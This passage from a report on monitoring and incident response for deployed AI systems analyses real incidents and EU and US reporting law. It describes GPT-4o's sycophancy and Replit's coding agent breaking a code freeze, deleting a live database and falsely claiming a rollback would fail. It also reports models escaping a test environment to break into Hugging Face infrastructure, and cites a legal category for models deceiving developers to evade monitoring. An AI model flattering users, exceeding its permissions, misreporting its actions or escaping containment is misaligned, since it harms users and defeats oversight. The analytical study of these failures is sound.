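| The share of refunds granted rises over eight weeks | None at first; lower the limit if losses grow | Reweight by type of request, rerun fixed prompts and regrade labelled replies | Reverse the change that caused the rise, or leave the agent alone if customers' needs have changed | The share returns to the baseline, or a named person approves a new one and records why |
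| Refund payments jump from two to 60 an hour | Pause payments but keep accepting requests | Check the accounts, product recalls and recent changes to the agent | Close the route used for fraud and limit total hourly payments | The shop knows the cause, and payments stay within the new limit after it resumes them in stages |
| The judge's verdicts on labelled replies change | Stop automatic actions based on its flags and have people review high-stakes replies | Compare its verdicts with human labels on old and recent replies | Recalibrate or replace the judge | People have measured its new error rates, and it has regraded the replies from the affected period |

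## Deployment cases: what was noticed, what was done and how long it took

Unlike the refund agent's operator, whose figures are invented, real operators usually have to act without knowing their error rates or costs. The public record of five incidents in 2025 and 2026 is detailed enough to show what went wrong, who noticed and how long the remedy took.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

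Experienced staff at OpenAI chat with each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discourage it. The company trusted the measurements over its testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

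The A/B test was a poor way to settle the question because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had partly trained the model on. A model that had learned to please users too much would probably score well. The test therefore added less evidence than it seemed to, just as a second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to contain the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. OpenAI therefore contained the problem about three days after the rollout began and restored the old version after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy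 in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident.

The rollback did not fix the gap in testing that had let the faulty update through. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its evaluations of misbehaviour such as deception mostly to track progress, and they had not directly blocked launches.

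### Claude, August to September 2025

The two Claude cases concern answer quality, not dangerous behaviour. They are useful mainly for studying detection, because Anthropic published the start and end dates of each fault.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's models. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

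The second bug began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. At about the same time, new code for choosing each token triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. Since December 2024, a workaround for a related problem had kept this fault from appearing, though Anthropic didn't know it. Its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

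Users noticed the decline first, but their complaints initially looked like normal variation (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Anthropic's evaluations missed it, which the company attributed partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). The company's privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

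An average can hide such a fault. In an invented example, a wrong server doubles the share of poor answers from 5 to 10 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of requests are affected, the overall share rises only to 5.04 per cent, which no practical control chart would detect. If 16 per cent are affected, it rises to 5.8 per cent. If people or a judge graded 1,000 answers a day, that second rise would be about as large, relative to chance variation, as the one that the shop's CUSUM took 8.5 days to detect. But an engineer who compared the two types of server directly would see 10 per cent against 5, and could detect that difference four times out of five with about 430 graded answers from each type.

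The average also did not show how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

For most of these faults, a single step both contained and corrected the problem. Anthropic rolled back the wrong setting on 2 September, after 8 days. It fixed the routing on 4 September, after 30 days, and finished extending the fix to every platform on 18 September. It rolled back the token-selection code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, after 10 days, and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after 18 days. Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there as well. This was sensible, since returning to code that had worked had little downside and did not require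 a diagnosis.

The public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), shows that a fault can continue after it has been declared resolved. On 9 September Anthropic described two issues as resolved. Three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters before deployment, so code could check part of what had been a vague complaint about quality. The company also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where the routing error had occurred.

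### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Complaints about Claude Code began again in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

| Change | Start | End | Days | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Slightly worse results in internal tests, with much shorter waits |
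| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | No fault found in code reviews or automated tests |
| A prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | No decline found in several weeks of internal testing |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reports that, in the meantime, a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and some users accused Anthropic of pretending nothing was wrong.

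The first change lasted longest, although it was the easiest to identify. Anthropic had made it to shorten long waits and had announced it inside the product. When users said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, the company made the effort setting more visible, but most users stayed with the new default. Anthropic restored the old default only after more complaints. A better control chart might not have shortened those 34 days, because the disagreement was about whether faster answers were worth the loss of quality.

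The second change introduced a bug, and its cause took more than a week to find and confirm. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Engineers found the third problem by removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately reversed the edit. Kaplan's 30-question test could barely have detected a drop of that size, even under the best settings.

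InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that none of the three changes altered the model's weights or Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software uses the model. The faults were in the harness, so only tests of the complete product could have exposed them. A monitor that sent fixed prompts straight to the model would have detected nothing wrong.

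Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version as customers. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt now has to go through a broad set of evaluations. Changes that might make the model less capable will also have a trial period and a gradual rollout.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin of the business-software community SaaStr. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

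According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data because the development and live versions of the app shared one database. Lemkin had warned it eleven times in capital letters, but it kept changing code without permission, breaking the freeze each time. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, so no coded check was in place to block a change or alert Replit.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began his public response by saying that the company had seen Lemkin's post, which suggests that Replit learned of the deletion from its customer's complaint and not from a monitor. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* dates the response to 20 July.

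The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he was able to restore the data manually (Fortune, 2025). Masad said that Replit had backups and that a customer could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack considered the incident mostly a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent. That seems a little harsh, since he was using the agent as his guide to the product. Still, the incident is a good reason never to rely on an agent's account of its own mistake.

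Replit's main fix was to separate the development and live databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them. By 24 July the separation applied to all new apps, and developers had to move changes into the live database themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can view live data for most apps through a read-only copy.

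The company thus made the separation standard for new apps no more than four days after its public statement. The freeze had relied on the agent to follow an instruction, whereas these measures limited what the agent could do and did not require a better model.

### Waymo, 2025

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses that were letting children on or off, then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Many of the incidents occurred in Texas, where this is illegal.

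Waymo gave the cause and the dates in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then drove on because their software wrongly classified them as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.

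Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued. The car received no citation, and Waymo only later recognised the event as the first of a series. Although each incident was a clear violation on its own, it was the rise in their rate that led engineers to investigate in October and find the cause.

The regulator acted on less evidence, opening an investigation on 17 October on the basis of one media report about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and concludes from this and the agency's contact with the company that similar incidents had probably happened before.

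Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a software fix outside its normal schedule. It installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, 44 to 56 days after the first known incident. On 2 December its safety board decided to file a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

While the problem continued, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the head of the regulator's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to, and mentioned 19 incidents the district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In January the district was still asking Waymo for changes (Education Week, 2026).

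In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that the company still decided on a recall because its behaviour should be better. This was reasonable, because an average over all kinds of driving is weak evidence about one rare situation. The absence of collisions does not prove that the passes were safe either. On their own, the 12 cited passes would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 22 per cent per pass.

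In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman objects to Waymo citing its crash record in public statements. He argues that a good average does not address a known danger to children that has recurred dozens of times. In the statement he criticises, Waymo also said that its performance around school buses had improved materially since the update.

The violations continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The violation was the same as in the autumn, but it was caused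 at least partly by a human error that the software fix had not addressed.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

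The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The earlier incidents may all have fallen within the eight weeks from 22 September, a much shorter period than the one that followed the fix. If so, and if 60 of every 100 incidents came after the fix, spread over 36 weeks of school, the weekly number would have fallen from 5 to about 1.7, a reduction of two thirds. But a partial reduction is still a poor result for a remedy that was supposed to keep the cars stationary, and the regulator has not yet established the causes of the later incidents.

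### Where the time went

The table counts days from the start of each fault, except for Waymo, where it counts from the first known incident.

| Fault | First to notice | Days to first containment or fix | Days to full fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Expert testers, before launch | 3 | 5 |
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | Users | 30 | 44 |
| Claude: stray characters | Users | 8 | 8 |
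| Claude: wrong choice of tokens | Users | 10 | 18 |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | Users | 34 | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Users | 15 | 15 |
| Claude Code: prompt edit | Engineers, with a wider evaluation | 4 | 4 |
| Replit: deleted database | Customer | None possible before the deletion | 4 or fewer after the company's statement, for new apps |
| Waymo: passing school buses | Waymo's monitoring | 44 | 56, but violations continued |

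In most cases, recognising the fault and finding its cause took longer than removing it. OpenAI's rollback took about a day, and Anthropic reversed the prompt edit as soon as an evaluation showed a drop. Waymo is a partial exception, since it finished installing its fix 18 days after deciding to issue one. Some of that time went into validating the new software, which is hard to avoid when a bad fix could cause a crash.

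Nine faults at four companies are too few to give a typical response time. The companies also supplied most of the dates, including those in Waymo's recall report, and decided when each fault began and which symptoms it explained. Slow declines that nobody explained are probably missing from the public record, because a company can publish a clear timeline only if it found the cause.

### Drift or a series of steps?

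Both Claude incidents began with changes that Anthropic could later date. The 2025 decline came from bugs introduced on 5 August and around 25 August, together with the traffic change of 29 August. The 2026 decline came from changes on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. To users, both incidents looked like drift because the answers seemed to get worse over several weeks, though not for everyone and not every day.

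Anthropic explains that each of the 2026 changes affected a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad and inconsistent degradation. None of the known faults was present from 10 to 16 April, between the second fix and the third change. A user who complained throughout the whole period may have encountered several different faults, or may sometimes have had a bad session that none of them caused.

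GPT-4o's sycophancy also came from a single update. Waymo's rate of violations rose over some weeks, but the company traced the rise to a single software release. None of the faults in these cases was a slow change in the model itself.

A dated list of changes would therefore have been at least as useful as a more sensitive chart. When complaints rise, an engineer can check what the company released shortly before and reverse the change most likely to be responsible, if that is safe. McAllister says Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes.

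Separate charts for each type of server, or for idle sessions, would also have helped. Anthropic could limit the extra false alarms by closely watching only the traffic affected by a recent change, for a few weeks after the change.

An adaptive baseline drawn from the previous four weeks would have hidden the first of the 2026 changes, because by early April all four of those weeks would have had lower reasoning effort.

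### Would sorting the evidence have helped?

Sorting the evidence into rule violations, judged failures and drift would probably have saved little time in the GPT-4o and Claude cases. The most important early evidence came from testers who felt that something was off or users who complained. These reports don't fit neatly into any of the three categories, so a scheme limited to them might have left the reports out or ranked them last.

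Before the launch, OpenAI in effect ranked its evidence by kind, giving more weight to evaluations and A/B tests than to testers' impressions, and it made the wrong decision. Weighing the stakes might have led to a better one. If a harmful launch would do ten times as much damage as a needless delay, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 1 in 11. Doubts from several experienced testers could well raise the chance above that threshold, even when test results are good.

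Replit's case is the strongest one for sorting the evidence. A change to a live database during a freeze is a rule violation that code can detect before the action runs. If Replit had treated the freeze as such a rule, a check could have blocked the deletion. Replit would have needed to build that check in advance, because sorting the evidence afterwards could not have saved the data. A coded test for stray characters could also have shortened one of the Claude faults.

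School-bus cameras recorded the violations, so Waymo's evidence was about as certain as any operator could want. It justified a fix for the whole fleet despite the good crash record. But the recordings did not show whether the cause was the prediction software or a remote assistant's wrong answer, and each needs a different correction. They also could not settle whether the cars should stay away from schools in the meantime, because that depended on the value of the service when school buses were running compared with the risk to a child crossing the road.

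## What the law requires after a single incident and after a trend

In most of these cases, the company decided whether to tell a regulator. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, requires manufacturers to report a single serious incident and also a significant rise in minor ones. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 contain a version of the first requirement but not the second.

### Incidents and trends in medical devices

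Under Article 87 of the regulation, an incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer normally has 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, but only 10 days after a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway and can add the details later. This makes sense because a needless report does far less harm than an unreported fault that later kills someone.

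Article 88 requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents or of expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has led, or may lead, to unacceptable risks. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), draft guidance from a group of member states' representatives, gives the example of adhesive patches that cause more skin rashes than the manufacturer's documents predict, although a single rash would not be reported. Another example is an eye device whose mild irritations start to turn into scratches on the cornea.

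The regulation therefore divides cases mainly by severity, and partly by whether the manufacturer expected them. Even a serious side effect is exempt from individual reporting if the manufacturer has described it in the product information, quantified it and included it in trend reporting. A failed automatic check, a doctor's opinion or a patient's complaint could lead to either an individual report or a trend report, because the kind of evidence doesn't decide which duty applies.

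Article 88 sets no deadline in days. MDCG advises manufacturers to send the first trend report only after a preliminary analysis, including any information on the possible cause and an assessment of whether the risk is unacceptable. They can correct the reported cause later, as in one of the draft's examples, where a manufacturer first blames a faulty component and then finds that customers had stored the device badly.

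### How a manufacturer sets the baseline and the threshold

The manufacturer writes down in advance how often it expects each kind of minor incident. Its surveillance plan must also specify the statistical method and the observation period over which it counts incidents. The draft guidance lets the manufacturer choose the method.

The period over which a company counts incidents affects whether and when it detects an increase. Suppose a company sells adhesive heart monitors and documents an expected two rashes per 1,000 uses. With 5,000 uses a month, it expects ten rashes. If it sets the limit at three standard deviations above that number, 20 or more rashes in a month count as a significant increase. If the true rate then rises by half, to 15 a month, each month has only about a one in eight chance of reaching the limit. Over a full year, the company would expect 120 rashes, and the same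 rule would set the limit at 153. The higher rate would produce about 180 rashes, so the company would detect the rise about 98 per cent of the time, but only at the end of the year.

A high baseline can also remove the duty. If the company had documented an expected rate of three rashes per 1,000 uses from the start, 15 a month would match it. The authorities can assess a trend report themselves and order further measures, but they may never see a trend that stays below a badly chosen threshold.

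The second condition in Article 88 excludes increases that are statistically significant but too small to matter. With five million uses a month, the company would expect 10,000 rashes, with a standard deviation of about 100. A rise of only 3 per cent would be statistically significant, though it might not affect whether the monitor is worth wearing.

A new kind of incident has no baseline frequency. MDCG recommends that the manufacturer analyse the incident, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then add an expected frequency to its documents so that it can detect later increases. If the incident is serious, the manufacturer must also report it under Article 87.

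Once the manufacturer has confirmed a trend, it must bring the frequency or severity of incidents back within the threshold, for example by changing the design, the label or user training. Under the draft guidance, a correction would count as effective when, for example, incidents have fallen below the threshold and no new countries are affected. These conditions are much like the refund agent's conditions for closing a case, except that a regulator can reject the result.

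The rule for laboratory tests, which is in a parallel regulation, comes closest to monitoring an AI model for drift. The manufacturer must report a significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the test's stated performance, without first having to show that the increase affects the balance of benefits and risks. MDCG lists a fall in sensitivity or specificity below the documented level as an example. The rule could cover software that looks for cancer in images of tissue samples.

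### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
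- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, normally has 15 days to report. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. These deadlines resemble those for medical devices, but the definition of a serious incident is narrower because it leaves out near misses. If a high-risk system is itself a medical device, the provider reports harm to health under the medical rules and only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

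The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that rolls a system back immediately, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would be wise to keep an exact copy of the faulty version with its prompt and settings.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. If it no longer does, the provider has to correct, withdraw or disable it. Article 72 doesn't require a report to the authorities when performance gets worse.

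### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But in 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It doesn't expressly postpone Articles 72 and 73, but until the definition applies, their duties probably don't cover any systems.

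One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

The rules will not apply to systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool sold in 2026 could therefore drift, becoming much less accurate as the job market changes, and the AI Act's monitoring duty would not apply because the tool's design had not changed.

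The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft lists misclassifications, "significant drops in accuracy" and downtime as possible incidents or malfunctions. Before the EU postponed the rules, Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The draft is evidence of how the Commission read the law in 2025, but it isn't binding.

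Guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission originally had to impose a standard template, but the amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance will probably leave providers to choose their own baselines, as the medical rules do.

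### Incidents at the AI laboratories

Providers of the largest general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, already have a separate duty under Article 55. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

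In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of whether the EU would enforce its AI rules. By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

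California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, either from stolen or altered model weights or from a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. In the fourth, the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This kind doesn't require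 harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A model that escaped from a test environment would not count as a loss of control under the law unless someone was injured or killed.

### Is there a trend report for AI?

Neither of these general AI laws has an equivalent of Article 88.

| Law | Single incident | Time limit | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Serious harm to health, including near misses | 2 to 15 days | Report a significant and harmful rise in less serious incidents |
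| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | Monitor performance; no trend report |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No trend report |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No trend report; large developers summarise some risk assessments |

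SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to report a trend. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal a growing danger, but the law doesn't require developers to count minor failures or compare them with a baseline.

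The AI Act can also cover some trends indirectly. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women more and more often, each rejection might look defensible, but the pattern could amount to illegal discrimination. The provider would then have to report the breach of fundamental rights as a serious incident, even though only a comparison of rejection rates revealed it. A fall in accuracy would not be reportable if it caused no serious harm and breached no obligation protecting fundamental rights, even if it appears on the draft guidance's list of malfunctions.

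A duty to report trends would be harder to write for AI than for medical devices. A manufacturer may sell the same device for years, but an AI company may change its model or prompt several times a month, and each change could be a reason to set a new baseline. Many companies would also use a model to judge which outputs count as failures, so the law would need to require them to test that judge on a fixed set of labelled cases, to show when only the judge had changed.

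A duty to report trends would be more useful for slow problems, such as the decline of Claude Code, where complaints lasted for weeks, and for comparing similar faults at different companies. It would help less with speed, since OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update in five days, probably before it could have finished the analysis that a medical trend report requires. The refund agent would probably fall outside all the laws in the table, because it is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, and the shop didn't develop the model.

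### Agreeing on changes in advance

An AI company that detects a trend can usually change its model at any time. But in the United States, a manufacturer of medical AI may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A review can take months, during which patients may continue to use the uncorrected version.

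Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. FDA guidance recommends that the manufacturer use the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

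Suppose a tool finds 90 per cent of strokes on brain scans. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for new scanners if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity stays above 88 per cent. The manufacturer tests each new version on 1,000 scans of strokes kept out of training. A version that finds 920 of the strokes passes, because its interval starts at about 90 per cent. A version that finds 890 fails, because its interval starts at 87 per cent, and the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to make the tool look for tumours.

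The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

These plans cover correction, so an operator still needs a monitor to decide when to use them. But they remove one reason for delay and make it harder to choose a convenient test after seeing the results. The FDA also expects manufacturers to tell users about the changes. That would have helped the rheumatologists in the study by Zhou and colleagues, because their AI scribe's vendor had updated its model without explaining the details.

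### The case for statistical monitoring in medicine

A plan for changes has limited use if nobody notices that a change is needed. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that hospitals often rely on occasional manual checks of average performance, which can detect a decline only after it has harmed patients.

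They propose two kinds of statistical test. The first checks whether the data have changed, for example because a hospital has started to treat older patients. The second, like the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, checks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed tolerance. If it has, the team looks for the affected patients, collects more labels for them and recalibrates the model. Doctors choose the tolerance by what matters clinically, so this test, like Article 88, combines statistical significance with a judgement about harm.

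The strongest objection, which Dolin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the second test needs correct diagnoses, which may arrive months later, cost a lot or never arrive. Suppose the stroke tool's sensitivity falls from 90 to 85 per cent. With 200 confirmed strokes from before the fall and 200 from after it, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect the fall less than half the time, even if doctors tolerated no fall at all. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 540 strokes in each period. If doctors tolerated a fall of 3 points, showing equally reliably that the fall exceeded this limit would take about 3,400 in each period. Few hospitals could collect that many quickly, so hospitals would have to pool their data, which could hide a problem at one of them.

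With only 200 strokes in each period, the lack of an alarm would be weak evidence that the tool is safe, so a hospital should also report the smallest decline its test could reliably detect.

A successful tool can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose an algorithm warns that 100 patients may deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. If the warnings lead doctors to prevent this in 20 of the 40, only 20 deteriorate. The share of warnings that appear correct falls from 40 to 20 per cent, although the algorithm is as accurate as before. A valid statistical test would detect this fall, but a team that responded by making the algorithm less sensitive could harm patients.

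Dolin and colleagues also limit their proposal to models that predict or diagnose, not language models. A correct answer is harder to define for a long clinical note than for a stroke. These objections don't justify continuing to rely on occasional checks, which need the same diagnoses and have no known error rates. Given the objections, it would be better to require hospitals to state what their monitoring can detect than to require one particular test.

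### What practitioners say is missing

The NIST workshops covered AI far beyond medicine, and participants described many of the same problems. Rao and colleagues recorded requests for baselines and thresholds, along with complaints about a lack of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. One participant asked how to detect when a model has become stale. Another said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, though recording it is extremely important. A threshold for action is hard to defend without that information.

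Participants were also unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents. AI incident databases each use their own criteria, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Counts from such databases would be a poor baseline for a trend, because a rise could just mean that journalists had become more interested. Rao and colleagues document these gaps but don't recommend any thresholds.

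One participant asked how quick interventions after alarms affect drift monitoring. If the shop lowers the refund agent's limit from $100 to $50 after an alarm, the agent will grant fewer refunds, and the chart will show an improvement even if the cause is still there. The shop would have to record the date of each intervention and compare only requests that the new limit doesn't affect, such as those under $50.

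Another problem discussed in the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed is harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that it may be invisible in any individual case. If an AI system gave 100,000 people slightly worse pension advice and each lost $20 a year, together they would lose $2 million a year. Probably none of them would complain, and under a law that covers only serious incidents, the provider might never have to report it.
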